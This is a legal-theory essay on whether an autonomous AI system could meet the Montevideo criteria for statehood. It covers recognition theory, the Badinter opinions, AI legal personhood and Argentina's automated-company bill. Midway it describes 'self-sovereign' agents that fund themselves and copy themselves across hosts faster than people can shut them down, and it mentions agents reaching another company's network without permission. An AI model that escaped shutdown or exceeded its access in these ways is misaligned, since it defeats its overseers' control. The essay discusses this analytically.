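# Could an Autonomous AI System Meet the Montevideo Criteria for Statehood?

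## The four criteria and the declaratory view of statehood

International lawyers usually judge whether an entity is a state by the four Montevideo criteria: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. The criteria come from the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States, a treaty that governments in the Americas concluded in 1933. Lawyers have since applied them to former colonies, breakaway provinces and self-proclaimed micronations. An autonomous AI system, which plans, acts and obtains what it needs to keep running without continuing human direction, would be a new kind of claimant. It might control a data centre, an inhabited piece of land, or many copies of itself, and it or its human supporters might argue that this amounts to a state. Assessing that argument requires knowing what the four criteria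 demand and whether a claimant also needs anyone's approval.

### The Convention and its parties

Delegates signed the Convention in Montevideo on 26 December 1933, at the Seventh International Conference of American States. The official text, the League of Nations' *Convention on Rights and Duties of States* (1936), lists delegations from twenty governments. Much of the treaty concerns intervention. Article 8 denies any state the right to intervene in another's affairs, and Article 11 commits the parties not to recognise territory that a state has taken by force. The United States delegation signed with a long reservation, most of it assurances that the Roosevelt administration opposed such intervention. The delegation also regretted that the short conference had apparently left no time to define the treaty's fundamental terms, and hoped that they would be defined soon. The treaty contains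 no such definitions, so anyone who applies it to a hard case must do without them.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and only a small minority of the world's states have joined the Montevideo Convention. The United States ratified it first, in July 1934, and it came into force that December, on the day the Dominican Republic ratified it. A May 2016 list appended to the text of the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933) has sixteen ratifications, all from the Americas. The list does not include Argentina or the host, Uruguay. Cambridge University Press' *The Making of States* (2024) puts the number at nineteen.

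Lawyers cite Article 1 even in disputes about Africa or the Balkans because its criteria are regarded as customary international law, which binds all states because states generally follow it and accept it as law. According to *International Legal Personality*, a textbook treatment of the subject, long usage had established the criteria as custom, and the Convention is a convenient restatement. *International Legal Persons*, by Currie, Forcese and colleagues, notes that only a handful of states are parties to the Convention, but that lawyers commonly take Article 1 to reflect custom.

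An earlier ruling supports this. In 1929, four years before the conference, a German–Polish arbitral tribunal had to decide when Poland had come into existence. In a passage that Cambridge University Press quotes, the arbitrators held that a state exists once its territory has "a sufficient consistency", even without exact borders, and it actually exercises independent public authority there. These conditions cover most of what Article 1 later set out.

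### What the four terms ask for

The article opens with "The state as a person of international law should possess the following qualifications". A person of international law, or an entity with international legal personality, can hold rights and duties under that law. States have this ability in full, and some other bodies, such as international organisations, have it in part. The English "should" is a little weaker than the equally official Spanish text, which says that a state *debe reunir los siguientes requisitos*, roughly "must meet the following requirements". Currie and colleagues also refer to prerequisites.

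For the meaning of each term they turn to the Restatement of foreign relations law, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, a body of United States lawyers. Put briefly, it comes to this:

- A permanent population: the entity must have a significant number of permanent inhabitants. Nomads who move in and out do not spoil the claim if others stay.
- A defined territory: there must be a territory, but its borders may be unsettled, and another state may claim some of it.
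- Government: some authority must carry out governmental functions and be able to represent the entity abroad. It may take any form.
- Capacity to enter into relations with other states: the entity needs the power, under its own constitution, to conduct foreign relations, and the political, technical and financial means to do so.

Lawyers call this approach "statehood as effectiveness", where effectiveness means actual control of territory and people rather than a legal title to control them. Applying the criteria means asking who lives in a place, who runs it, and whether those who run it can deal with foreign governments. A deed to the land or a written constitution helps only as evidence of these facts.

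### Does a state need recognition?

An existing state recognises another entity when it formally accepts that entity as a state. It can also recognise a group as the government of an existing state, which raises different problems. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether statehood depends on recognition. On the declaratory view, an entity is a state once it meets the criteria in fact, and recognition only acknowledges this. The constitutive view holds that an entity becomes a state only when existing states recognise it.

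The Convention takes the declaratory view. Article 3 begins, "The political existence of the state is independent of recognition by the other states", and then lists rights that a state holds even before recognition. Under Article 6, recognising a state merely means accepting its personality, with the rights and duties that international law attaches to it.

Lassa Oppenheim, whose 1905 treatise became a standard work, defended the constitutive view, writing that a state becomes an international person "through recognition only and exclusively". But Green (2022), in *The Creation of States as a Cardinal Point*, points out that the same treatise treats the formation of a new state as a matter of fact and not of law, so Oppenheim can be cited for either side. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held the declaratory view in 1929 but the constitutive one by 1941. The constitutive view grew out of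 positivism about international obligation, roughly the idea that states owe only what they have agreed to owe. If that is right, a new state cannot impose duties on existing states just by coming into existence.

Hersch Lauterpacht gave the constitutive view its most persuasive defence. He argued that somebody has to decide whether an emerging community has become a state, which is often a difficult question of fact and law. In his view, an impartial international body would be best, but because none exists, existing states must decide, and they should do so as a legal duty, not as a matter of policy.

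In *The Creation of States in International Law*, the leading modern study of the subject, James Crawford (2006) argues that this reasoning proves too much. Whether a state has used force lawfully is also a difficult question of fact and law, yet nobody supposes that one government's opinion settles it. Recognition also fails to provide the certainty that Lauterpacht wanted. Guatemala did not recognise Belize, Greece did not recognise Macedonia, and Czechoslovakia did not recognise Liechtenstein. If statehood depended on recognition, these countries would have existed as states for some governments but not for others. Kelsen accepted this consequence, holding that a state exists legally only in its relations to other states. Lauterpacht accepted it too, but called it a "grotesque spectacle".

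Crawford's strongest argument against the constitutive view concerns invalid recognition. Governments and lawyers accept that some acts of recognition are unlawful or void, and Lauterpacht himself allowed for the possibility. But recognition can be wrong only if there is a test of statehood apart from recognition, and the constitutive view is false if such a test exists.

Crawford (2019), in *Recognition of states and governments*, considers the proposal that the United Nations decide collectively which entities are states, a task individual states do badly. He finds a gap in it. The two Koreas joined the organisation some 43 years after declaring independence, and a theory that makes membership decisive cannot explain their status in the meantime. The UN Charter also makes statehood a condition of membership, so statehood can hardly be a result of it.

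The declaratory view is the stronger one, though some points count against it. Its classic statement comes from the *Tinoco* arbitration of the 1920s, in which William Howard Taft had to decide whether Federico Tinoco's regime, which some states had never recognised, had been the government of Costa Rica. Costa Rica's own statehood was not in doubt, and Crawford concedes that one might give recognition a larger role where a whole new state is in question. Some scholars still defend the constitutive view. Finck, writing about unrecognised entities, concludes that a government's effective control of people and territory does not produce a state in the legal sense without international recognition. Kilibarda would instead ask whether recognition makes an entity's statehood "opposable" to another state, meaning that the other state must respect it. Crawford also freely grants that calling Taiwan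 or Somaliland a state has little practical value if no one will deal with it as one.

Even so, the declaratory view is the one to use in assessing an AI system's claim to statehood. The system would very probably start with no recognition, so under the constitutive view its claim would fail before anyone examined its population, territory or government. The declaratory view treats statehood as a question of fact, which one can ask about any entity.

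Taft's award also supports treating recognition as evidence. He reasoned that when other states refuse to recognise a claimant, this usually indicates that it lacks the independence and control that international law requires. The refusal carries less weight when those states are really objecting to the claimant's irregular origins. Someone judging an AI's claim would therefore have to ask why governments were refusing to recognise it. Their refusal would bear on the criteria if their reason was that the AI did not control the territory, but not if they were simply unwilling to deal with a machine.

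### The Badinter Commission

The best-known modern statement of the declaratory view came out of the break-up of Yugoslavia. In August 1991 the European Community called a peace conference and set up an arbitration commission. Robert Badinter, president of the French Constitutional Council, chaired the commission, and the heads of four other European constitutional courts sat with him. That November Lord Carrington, who presided over the conference, asked the commission to consider a dispute among the republics. Serbia said that the republics declaring independence were seceding from a Yugoslavia that would continue without them, while other republics said that Yugoslavia was breaking up and that all six were its equal successors.

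The commission answered in Opinion No. 1 of 29 November 1991, which Pellet reprints in full in *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee*. It held that the existence or disappearance of a state is a question of fact and that the effects of recognition are "purely declaratory". It defined a state as a community that consists of "a territory and a population subject to an organized political authority" and is characterised by sovereignty. It treated a state's constitution and form of internal organisation as mere facts, which matter because they help to show how far the government's control over the population and territory extends.

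The commission then applied this to Yugoslavia. It reasoned that a federal state exists only where the federal organs represent the component republics and wield effective power. Four republics had said they wanted independence, the federal bodies no longer represented the whole federation, and neither the federation nor the republics could make a ceasefire hold. The commission concluded that Yugoslavia was "in the process of dissolution".

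The commission's opinions carry no formal authority, since they were not binding and the commission had no treaty basis. In *The European Community Arbitration Commission on Yugoslavia*, Craven (1996) nonetheless regards them as authoritative statements of the law, because the commission's members were independent of the disputing parties, worked in a broadly judicial way and relied on general international law. Woźnica (2025) is more suspicious and argues that nobody can assess the commission's work apart from its political background.

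The governments that had set up the commission did not feel bound by it. The commission found that Macedonia met the Community's conditions for recognition and entered a reservation about minority rights in Croatia, but the member states recognised Croatia and withheld recognition from Macedonia. Their decisions do not undermine the declaratory view, though they reflect badly on the commission. Greece's dispute with Macedonia delayed recognition for some years, but, as Crawford notes, everyone treated Macedonia as a state in the meantime.

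The phrase "question of fact" needs some care because, in a passage that Green quotes, Crawford says a state is a fact in the way that a treaty is, not in the way that a chair is. It is a legal status that certain rules attach to a state of affairs. So an AI's claim cannot rest on an inventory of its servers, generators and staff alone. Somebody also has to say which of those facts count, and under which rule.

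### What is wrong with Article 1

The obvious omission from the list is independence, which means freedom from another state's legal authority and, in substance, from its direction. The 1929 arbitrators had required independent public authority. In the preface to his first edition, Crawford summarised the traditional criteria as including a "substantial degree of independence" alongside territory, population and government. His second edition spends more than twenty-five pages on independence but only about one on capacity to enter into relations with other states, the fourth item in Article 1.

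The four criteria also omit legality. Crawford called the standard view that only effectiveness counts "too simple", and asked whether law had come to impose further conditions on how a state may be created. In the second edition he argued more strongly that because international law now treats self-determination, basic human rights and the ban on annexing territory by force as fundamental, conceding that statehood is purely a question of fact would be "a form of unilateral disarmament". This is in tension with the language of Opinion No. 1. Crawford firmly held the declaratory view, but he thought recognition acknowledges a status with legal as well as factual conditions.

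Another criticism of the criteria is that governments do not follow them. Kumar (2024), in *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, points out that states accepted the Congo as independent when it had no effective government, while Britain withheld recognition from Somaliland, which had one. Kumar concludes that the criteria are inadequate and even irrelevant today. Etone and Fellows, in *Shackled by Montevideo*, argue that the criteria are based on a single European model of political life and so exclude indigenous peoples who have their own claims to territory and self-government.

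Kumar's examples do not fully support the conclusion. Somaliland is a problem for Article 1 only if recognition decides who is a state, which the declaratory view denies. The Congo is a better example, but it was emerging from colonial rule, and Kumar says that states accepted a lower standard of effectiveness in decolonisation. Crawford had described the general pattern decades earlier, writing that much depends on what an entity claims and in what setting, so stable government or independence may be an almost nominal requirement in one case and a strict one in another.

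The government criterion is also applied more leniently to existing states. Somalia and Liberia have both had periods with hardly any working government, and Crawford insisted that neither had ceased to be a state. An AI-run claimant would be new and would have no colonial past to plead, so the criterion would very likely be applied strictly.

Despite these objections, Article 1 is still what Currie and colleagues call a "useful starting point". Crawford criticised it too, but he ended his book by describing the criteria for statehood as a general standard that one can apply, though often with difficulty where claims conflict. The gaps he found are reasons to add to the list. A new claimant with no special history therefore has almost no chance of qualifying if it fails one of the four criteria, and even if it meets them all, questions of independence and legality remain.

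### Models, weights and copies

Each of these tests assumes that the entity being tested can be identified. An AI model is a program produced by training, and its behavior depends on a very large set of stored numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can duplicate them exactly. A computer runs the model by loading the weights, and each running instance is a copy. Many copies can run at once from the same weights, in different buildings and under different governments, and an operator can shut one down without affecting the weights or the other copies. "The AI" that claims to be a state could therefore be the weights, a single copy, or all the copies together.

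## What exactly is claiming to be a state

Even if everyone agrees that "the AI" means all the copies running from one set of weights, it is still unclear how that AI relates to the state it is supposed to be. Costa Rica has a people, a territory and a government, but it is not the same thing as any of them. It remained the same state when Federico Tinoco's regime fell and another government took over. A state also continues to exist as nearly all its inhabitants die and others replace them over a century or so. States also survive the loss of a province or, like Somalia, of a working government.

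The distinction determines who is responsible for what. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state organ counts as the conduct of the state, as does that of a body exercising state authority or acting under state direction. Scholars have begun to debate how this applies when the organ is a machine. Bérénice Boutin would not hold the state responsible when a fully autonomous system exceeds its mandate and the causal link to any official is weak. Paola Gaeta argues that the state may still be responsible because a state actor deployed the system. A critic of Boutin on Verfassungsblog (2024) objects that causation is not relevant to this part of the law. All three treat the AI as acting for a state, as a ministry or police force does.

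"Could an AI be a state?" therefore runs together four questions:

- Is the AI the government, making and enforcing the rules for some people in some place?
- Is it the population, or part of it?
- Is it the owner of the land?
- Is it the state itself?

Answering yes to one of these questions does little to answer the others. For example, someone can own every building on an island but have no say in its laws, and a king can rule a country while owning very little of it.

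### Three invented claimants

Three made-up cases help to keep these roles apart.

| Claimant | The facts | The AI's clearest role |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre claimant | An AI controls a 100-megawatt data centre on 2 square kilometres, with 60 human technicians on contract | Holder of the land, and employer |
| Island claimant | An AI runs the administration, courts and police of an island with 3,000 human residents and its own power plant | Government |
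| Copies claimant | 50,000 copies of one AI run on rented servers in 12 countries, with no land and no human members | Population (if copies can be one) and government |

In the island claim, the island would be the state and the AI would be its government. If the claim succeeded, "AI state" would be a slightly misleading name, because the new state would be a human community with an unusual form of government. It would still be the same state if an elected council later replaced the AI.

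The data-centre AI controls a site, as any landowner or tenant might. Its contracts with its 60 technicians make it their employer but do not yet make it their government. Its supporters would have to identify a population, either the technicians or the copies running inside the building, and show that the AI governs it.

The claimant made up of AI copies has neither people nor land. Its supporters need the copies to count as inhabitants, and whether they can is a hard question. They also need the copies to be the government, since there is nobody else to govern. Of the three cases, this one most tempts people to say that the AI is the state.

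### Could the AI be the state itself?

On the ordinary reading of the question, an AI system could not be a state, however clever or worthy it was. To say that it could is what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and playing fields, then asks where the university is, as if it were another building. Someone who says that an AI is a state makes the reverse mistake, taking one of the buildings for the university. In the Badinter Commission's definition, the state is the whole community. An AI might be the political authority over that community, and might conceivably be among its population, but neither of those is the community itself. The same is true of human rulers. Louis XIV supposedly said that he was the state, but the French state continued after he died in 1715.

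An opponent could answer that this only works if ruler and ruled are different. Suppose a few hundred of the 50,000 copies make rules and the rest follow them. Lawmakers, officials and subjects all run from the same weights, and after listing them, nothing else seems to be left that could be "the state". Human politics has come fairly close to this. In an assembly democracy, the citizens who pass the laws are the people who must obey them, and ancient Greek treaties named "the Athenians" as a party where a modern treaty would name Athens.

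This answer shows that one system might supply both the people and the government, but not that the system and the state are the same thing. A woman can be the sole shareholder, sole director and only employee of a company, and the company's debts are still not automatically hers. The roles stay distinct even when one person or system fills them all. If the copies replaced their weights with those of a newer model, we could not decide whether the state was still the same just by deciding whether the AI was.

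An AI also would not become a state by ruling copies of itself, whether or not the copies can disobey. If they can't, because they are really one agent in many places, the system is controlling itself, which is not the same as governing. If they can, they are many agents, and "the AI" is a collective name like "the Athenians". The state would then be whatever those agents had organised among themselves.

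Anyone who claims that an AI is a state should be able to name the state's people, territory and government, and say which of these the AI is supposed to be. Many such claims will turn out to be about government. Some will be about property, and those are much weaker.

### How autonomous is autonomous?

All three claimants are supposed to run without continuing human direction, and this comes in degrees. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, offer a useful set of definitions. Their self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that can keep itself going, by getting and spending resources, and can plan and act through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It has four properties:

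- Operational independence: it uses tools, runs programs and deals with online services without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it obtains and manages enough money and computing power to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between machines, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its strategies or tools when conditions change.

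Qu and colleagues arrange these into four levels, each adding to the one before. At Level 1, an agent can carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and money, and can stop the agent by revoking a password. An agent reaches Level 2 when it controls its own funds and breaks even, meaning its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs. Those costs include running the model, tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. A Level 2 agent still depends on one host, so shutting down that host stops the agent regardless of how much money it has.

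At Level 3 the agent can start new copies elsewhere and give them its keys and memory. It then survives as long as it starts copies faster than people shut them down. If hosting companies shut down 500 of the 50,000 copies a day and the system started 600, it would grow. At Level 4 it can also revise its own methods and code, test the changes and put them to use. At that point no single company or government directs or controls it.

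On this scale, the data-centre claimant could be at Level 2, since cutting the power to one site would stop it. The copies claimant would need Level 3 to last for long, because it depends on providers in 12 countries that may not want to host it.

The definition of "sovereign" is narrower than the word suggests. None of its four properties involves land, inhabitants or a government, and a Level 4 agent that trades cryptocurrency from rented servers is no closer to meeting Article 1 than a human trader is. Qu and colleagues also consider only agents that keep the high-level goals their developers gave them, so an agent could reach Level 4 while still pursuing someone else's purposes. Conversely, a Level 1 system could run the island's courts while the residents paid its bills. Whether supporting itself financially counts towards a state's independence is a separate question.

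In April 2026 Qu and colleagues wrote that fully self-sovereign agents did not yet exist, though they expected them soon. According to a later essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, the frontier systems of 2026 may well have all four capabilities already. But having these capabilities doesn't mean that a system is at large and using them. The agents in the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident reached another company's network without permission but never left OpenAI's own hardware. Still, a system that could plan, earn and copy itself without a human sponsor is no longer hard to imagine, while a claimant to statehood with land and residents still is.

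### Legal persons under domestic law

An AI may appear in court as a legal person long before it controls any territory, and its supporters may present this as a step towards statehood. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties under a country's domestic law. A company, for example, can usually own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Chesterman's *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020) lists temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador as existing legal persons.

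Chesterman has little doubt that a state could add AI systems to that list, and he expects other states would probably accept this. But he finds the arguments for doing so too weak. Some are instrumental, such as the argument that there should be somebody to sue if an AI causes harm. Chesterman replies that people often overstate these gaps in liability, and that a new legal person would shift responsibility away from the makers and users who bear it now. They would then have a reason to transfer their risks to the AI system.

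Other arguments hold that an AI deserves personhood because it has become, or will become, too much like a human being to count as property. Chesterman takes this seriously but notes that similar arguments have had little success for animals. A New York court accepted that chimpanzees were intelligent and self-aware but refused them personhood because they could not bear legal duties. Chesterman finds this reasoning odd, since infants can't bear them either, but thinks the result is a bad sign for machines. He also points out that a corporation, the usual comparison for an AI, consists of human beings and acts through them, whereas humans merely make an AI.

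Lawyers have several theories of why companies are persons. Some see corporate personality as a convenient device for the members, others as a fiction created by law, and others as a real feature of an entity that exists before the law recognises it. Chesterman observes, as a premise of his argument, that whichever theory one prefers, recognition as a person before the law in practice "remains in the gift of the State". A company exists only because some state's law provides for it, whereas on the declaratory view nobody grants statehood. So a certificate of incorporation, even one with an AI's name on it, is not evidence that an entity meets any of the Montevideo criteria.

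### Argentina's companies without humans

In June 2026 President Javier Milei's government proposed a bill that took this question beyond the law journals. The News International's *Argentina moves to legalize AI-run ‘non-human corporations’ in world-first proposal* (2026) reported that the bill would let AI-managed companies own assets and make contracts, with limited liability. The plan drew on academic work by Emiliano Kargieman, who runs the satellite company Satellogic.

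Reports disagree about what the bill would do for the AI. Pessarini (2026), in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*, describes it as granting legal personality to artificial intelligence. In Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026), Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's company regulator, says that the press has made more of the bill than it contains and that AI is not yet a subject of law in the country, though he would make it one so that the state could regulate it. The wording that Pessarini quotes supports Vítolo's reading, because it defines an "automated company" as one that needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. The company would be the legal person and the AI would run it, much as a government runs a state without being one.

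The bill then met resistance. Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*, an official account of a committee hearing on 11 August, explains that the bill would replace a companies law in force since 1972. At the hearing, the company lawyer Ricardo Nissen said that the bill was good only for limiting business owners' liability, which is close to Chesterman's worry. Nine days later, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government would amend the bill. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, said that every automated company would need a responsible human or legal person, and El Día concluded that this ruled out a company with no human participation. In late September the bill was still in committee.

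Elsewhere, people are trying to get a similar result from existing law. Chesterman describes a proposal by Shawn Bayern for the United States, in which a person forms a limited liability company, adds an AI system as a member and then resigns, leaving the company with no human members. Chesterman thinks this requires a "somewhat tortured" reading of the statutes. Brensing (2026) wants structured cooperation between humans and AI systems instead of an approach based on control, and is developing a pilot that uses limited companies in the EU.

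### Why owning everything is not enough

Even if one of these schemes works and the data-centre AI ends up running a company that holds title to the 2 square kilometres, the building, the power supply and every server, the AI would still have no state. The company's title is a right under the law of the country where the land lies, so relying on it means relying on that country's authority over the land. That country's registry records the title, its courts enforce it, and its parliament can tax or expropriate the site.

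If the company bought the whole island, it would become the landlord of 3,000 people, who would still vote in their country's elections and call its police. Unlike a landlord, a state has authority over everyone in its territory, including visitors and landlords.

The Dutch East India Company fought wars, signed treaties and governed towns in Asia, but it did so under a charter from the Dutch government, and its possessions passed to the Dutch state when it collapsed in the 1790s. A company could come closer to statehood only by keeping the local police and courts out and enforcing its own rules. Its claim would then rest on what it controlled rather than on its property deeds.

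### What scholars have said about AI in international law

A few scholars have asked whether an AI could hold rights and duties under international law directly, without a company or a state in between. Ivanova (2019), in a University of Cape Town dissertation titled *Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence under International Law*, examines each existing kind of international person to see where an AI might fit. Ivanova favours the theory that anything involved in legal relations can be a legal person, whether or not it is human or conscious. On that theory, the concept of a person does not exclude AI.

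On states, though, she asks whether an AI could *govern* one. She finds a state run completely by an AI hard to imagine and thinks it may never be realistic. That was in early 2019, and such a state is easier to imagine now.

Ivanova is more open to an international organisation run by an AI, though she finds that hard to picture too. States that had already experimented with legal personality for AI in their domestic law might set one up with narrow goals, limited powers and a fund to compensate anyone it harmed. As a legal basis, she cites the International Court of Justice, which held in 1949 that the United Nations has the international personality it needs to do its work, and accepted that the range of international persons could grow with the needs of the international community. She concedes that putting an AI in charge might make it even harder to hold anyone responsible, but replies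 that international organisations already escape liability fairly often. An international organisation would suit the copies claimant better than statehood because it needs neither territory nor a population. However, states would have to be willing to create it, and it would have only the powers they chose to give it.

Tzimas, in *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the “International Law Supremacy” Principle*, worries that an advanced AI spread across cyberspace might have no legal tie to any place, so no state would have authority over it. National legal systems assume that every person, human or artificial, is in a place that belongs to a state. Tzimas therefore wants a treaty to decide what kind of legal persons such systems should be. Until then, he would treat systems that are more than tools but not yet fully autonomous as a global commons, roughly like the high seas or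 Antarctica. Nobody would own them, the international community would manage them, and everyone would share the benefits.

His premise is too strong. The 50,000 copies run on machines in 12 countries, and each machine sits in a building that some government's police can enter. But if he were right, an AI would fail Article 1 because of the same lack of any tie to territory that, in his view, makes AI a matter for international law.

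Neither Ivanova nor Tzimas argues that an AI could itself be a state. Ivanova comes closest, speculating that political organisation may shift towards control by AI in the distant future. She adds that the state should not then be thought of in its current legal form and definition, so she is speculating about a successor to the state. An AI claiming statehood today would have to meet the current definition.

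## Permanent population and whether copies of an AI can be one

Under that definition a state needs inhabitants, though not many. Tuvalu has roughly 10,000 people and Nauru about 12,000, and each has one vote in the UN General Assembly, as India does. Estimates for Vatican City, which is not a UN member, range from about 500 to 900 residents. Governments have never specified how many people make up the significant number that the Restatement requires. The island claimant's 3,000 residents are plainly enough, and even the data centre's 60 technicians are not obviously too few. The minimum may be more than one, however. When a German court ruled on the North Sea platform Sealand, it looked for a community, and a single resident, like the one on the AI-run Sensay Island, can hardly form one.

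"Permanent" is harder to interpret than "population". It applies to the community as a whole, since individual inhabitants die, emigrate and go away for years at a time. In 1961 a volcanic eruption forced the few hundred people of Tristan da Cunha, a British island in the South Atlantic, to evacuate to England. Most returned in 1963, and it would be odd to call them a new population.

Inhabitants may also keep moving. In December 1974 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Western Sahara had belonged to nobody when Spain colonised it in the 1880s and, if not, what legal ties it had with Morocco and with the "Mauritanian entity". Most of the people there had been nomads who followed the rain and the pasture. In *Western Sahara* (1975), an advisory opinion, the judges found that the territory had not been ownerless, because its peoples were "socially and politically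 organized in tribes and under chiefs competent to represent them" (quoted in vest-sahara.no's *The Question of Sovereignty in the Western Sahara Conflict*). Spanish officials had made agreements with those chiefs. On the second question, the judges found that some of the tribes had owed allegiance to the Sultan of Morocco.

The opinion concerned title to land, and the judges did not call the tribes a state. It does support the view that people can belong to a place without a fixed address in it, provided they have some common organisation. The Saharan tribes moved within one desert and came back to the same wells, so they still lived in a particular area, though a large one. An AI's supporters may cite the opinion because copies also move between servers, but the 50,000 copies are scattered over 12 countries that have nothing in common except companies that rent out servers.

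### Vatican City and the resident staff

An AI with a workforce but no citizens would cite Vatican City as a precedent. The city covers about 0.44 square kilometres, less than a quarter of the area of the data-centre claimant's site. Italy and the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, created it by treaty in 1929 so that the pope would not have to live under another state's sovereignty. Under a 2011 law, its citizens are the cardinals who live in the city or in Rome, the Holy See's diplomats, and people who live in the city because of their office or service there. A citizen's spouse or child can also become a citizen. Nobody qualifies by birth alone, and citizenship generally ends when the job does. Swiss Guards, for example, sign up for at least 26 months, are citizens while they serve, and then usually go home to Switzerland.

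Vatican City has a population of office-holders, with constant turnover and hardly any births, yet most governments treat it as a state. Some lawyers have doubted that such a population is permanent. If they are right, Vatican City is an exception to the requirement. The Holy See got that exception because it had kept sending and receiving diplomats through the 59 years when it governed no territory, and because Italy, which controlled the land, ceded it by treaty. An AI would have neither advantage, so it could not rely on the exception.

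Vatican City's population probably does count as permanent. People have lived there continuously since 1929 as a community with its own law, and successors take over the offices of those who leave. If this population counts, a state does not need births or lifelong residents, and supporters of the data-centre AI can fairly argue that staff turnover does not defeat their case.

If the 60 technicians drive home at the end of a shift, the Vatican's example does not support counting them as a permanent population. It employs several thousand lay people who live in Italy and come in to work, and nobody counts them as part of its population.

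If they lived on the site, they would be more comparable to the Vatican's residents, but also to the staff of Argentina's Orcadas base, on an island in the Antarctic Treaty area. People have lived at Orcadas continuously since 1904, yet standard reference works list Antarctica as having no permanent population. Length of occupation cannot explain the difference, since Orcadas had already been occupied for 25 years when Vatican City became a state. The people at Orcadas are Argentines on a posting who live under Argentine law and return to Argentina when the posting ends, whereas a resident of Vatican City belongs to the Vatican for as long as he or she serves there.

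### Nationality and attachment

This belonging takes the legal form of nationality, and the classic account of nationality comes from the Nottebohm case. Friedrich Nottebohm, a businessman and a German national by birth, had lived in Guatemala for decades. In October 1939, a few weeks into the Second World War, he became a citizen of Liechtenstein, and early in 1940 he returned to Guatemala on his new passport. Guatemala later took most of his property under its laws on enemy aliens, and Liechtenstein sued on his behalf.

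In the *Nottebohm Case* (1955), the International Court of Justice dismissed the claim without ruling on its merits. E-International Relations quotes the court's finding of "the absence of any bond of attachment" between Nottebohm and Liechtenstein, in contrast to his long and close connection with Guatemala. SCC Online's *Nottebohm Case Interpretation of Nationality under International Law* quotes the court's definition of nationality as "the legal bond having as its basis a social fact of attachment".

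That definition has fared poorly since. Peter Spiro's *Nottebohm and ‘Genuine Link’* (2019) argues that a genuine link has never been a general requirement of international law, and that later tribunals have made little use of the idea. An association for the citizenship-by-investment industry published the paper, and its members have an interest in that conclusion, though it may well be correct.

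For a new claimant, the order of events matters more than this dispute. Only a state can confer nationality, so nationality depends on statehood, as Crawford points out. A claimant's people cannot yet be its nationals, and it would be unfair to require that they be. One can still ask whether they have the underlying attachment, meaning that they live in the territory under the claimant's rules and have their affairs centred there. The 3,000 islanders clearly do. The technicians' contracts show only a financial attachment. Giving the technicians passports would not strengthen the AI's claim, just as Liechtenstein's grant of nationality did not help Nottebohm.

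### Does a population have to be human?

The delegates in Montevideo were surely thinking only of people. Whether that settles what can count as a population matters for the data-centre and copies claimants, because both would count running copies.

The case for counting only humans rests on how other international law treats a population. States confer nationality on natural persons, meaning individual human beings as opposed to companies, and owe human rights to those under their authority. Peoples have a right of self-determination, though whether copies could be a "people" depends on matters discussed later, along with how the AI took power. Nearly all of this law would have nothing to apply to if the population were machines.

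The argument from nationality is weak because ships, aircraft and companies have nationalities too. Thousands of ships are Panamanian, but Panama doesn't count them in its population. Nationality therefore doesn't settle whether AI systems can be part of a population.

The argument from human rights is better. Much of a modern state's purpose is to fulfil duties to the people who live in it, and an entity with no people would have a state's privileges while owing hardly anything to anyone. But an entity does not violate human rights merely by having no people, just as a state with no prisoners does not violate the rule against mistreating prisoners. The argument establishes that human rights treaties were written for humans. It shows that a state needs a human population only if a population must consist of the beings those treaties protect, and that assumption is close to the conclusion.

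Supporters of a wider reading point out that the word "human" does not appear in Article 1 or in the Badinter Commission's definition of a state. This omission proves very little. Biologists speak of populations of penguins, but an island with 50,000 penguins and no people is still considered uninhabited. Supporters need to explain why AI systems should count as a population for statehood when penguins do not.

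*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can dissolve them. Natural persons already exist, and the law only recognises them. In the paper, "natural" means the opposite of "conventional", not of "manufactured", so an AI system could be a natural person in law if it were the right kind of being.

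Alexander and colleagues propose giving some future systems a legal identity. Humans normally get this status through registration at birth, and it is their usual route to a nationality. The UN's working definition of legal identity mentions name, sex, and place and date of birth, so the documents would need to be adapted for AI systems. Alexander and colleagues suggest an "existence certificate".

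This fits the declaratory view of statehood rather well, since a machine of the right kind would be a natural person before any government certified it. Incorporating a machine would not make it a natural person, because according to Alexander and colleagues, nobody can turn a fictional person into a natural one.

Alexander and colleagues answer the objection that human rights law is about humans with precedents for reading old words more broadly, including a 1929 ruling that women in Canada were "persons" who could sit in the Senate. They also ask what the law should do if humanoid extraterrestrials landed and wanted to join human society. If 3,000 of them settled an island, raised their young there and kept the peace, it would be hard to maintain that the island had no population because its inhabitants were not human. The strict human-only reading is therefore difficult to defend in principle.

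But extraterrestrials of this sort would have separate bodies and long lives, and each would be in one place at a time. Alexander and colleagues ask which copy of a duplicated language model would be the legal person, and whether a retrained model would still be the same one. This is part of why they want the law to keep treating present systems as objects. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) list what a machine might need to qualify: reasoning, autonomy, a persistent identity over time, and sentience or consciousness, and perhaps also a disposition to act morally and the ability to keep promises. They judge that language models do not meet these criteria. Persistent identity is a particular problem, because one unchanging model runs as billions of short-lived, overlapping instances.

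Governments have given almost no support to the wider reading of "permanent population". Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, though the legal effect is unclear. Utah passed a law in 2024 denying AI systems legal personhood.

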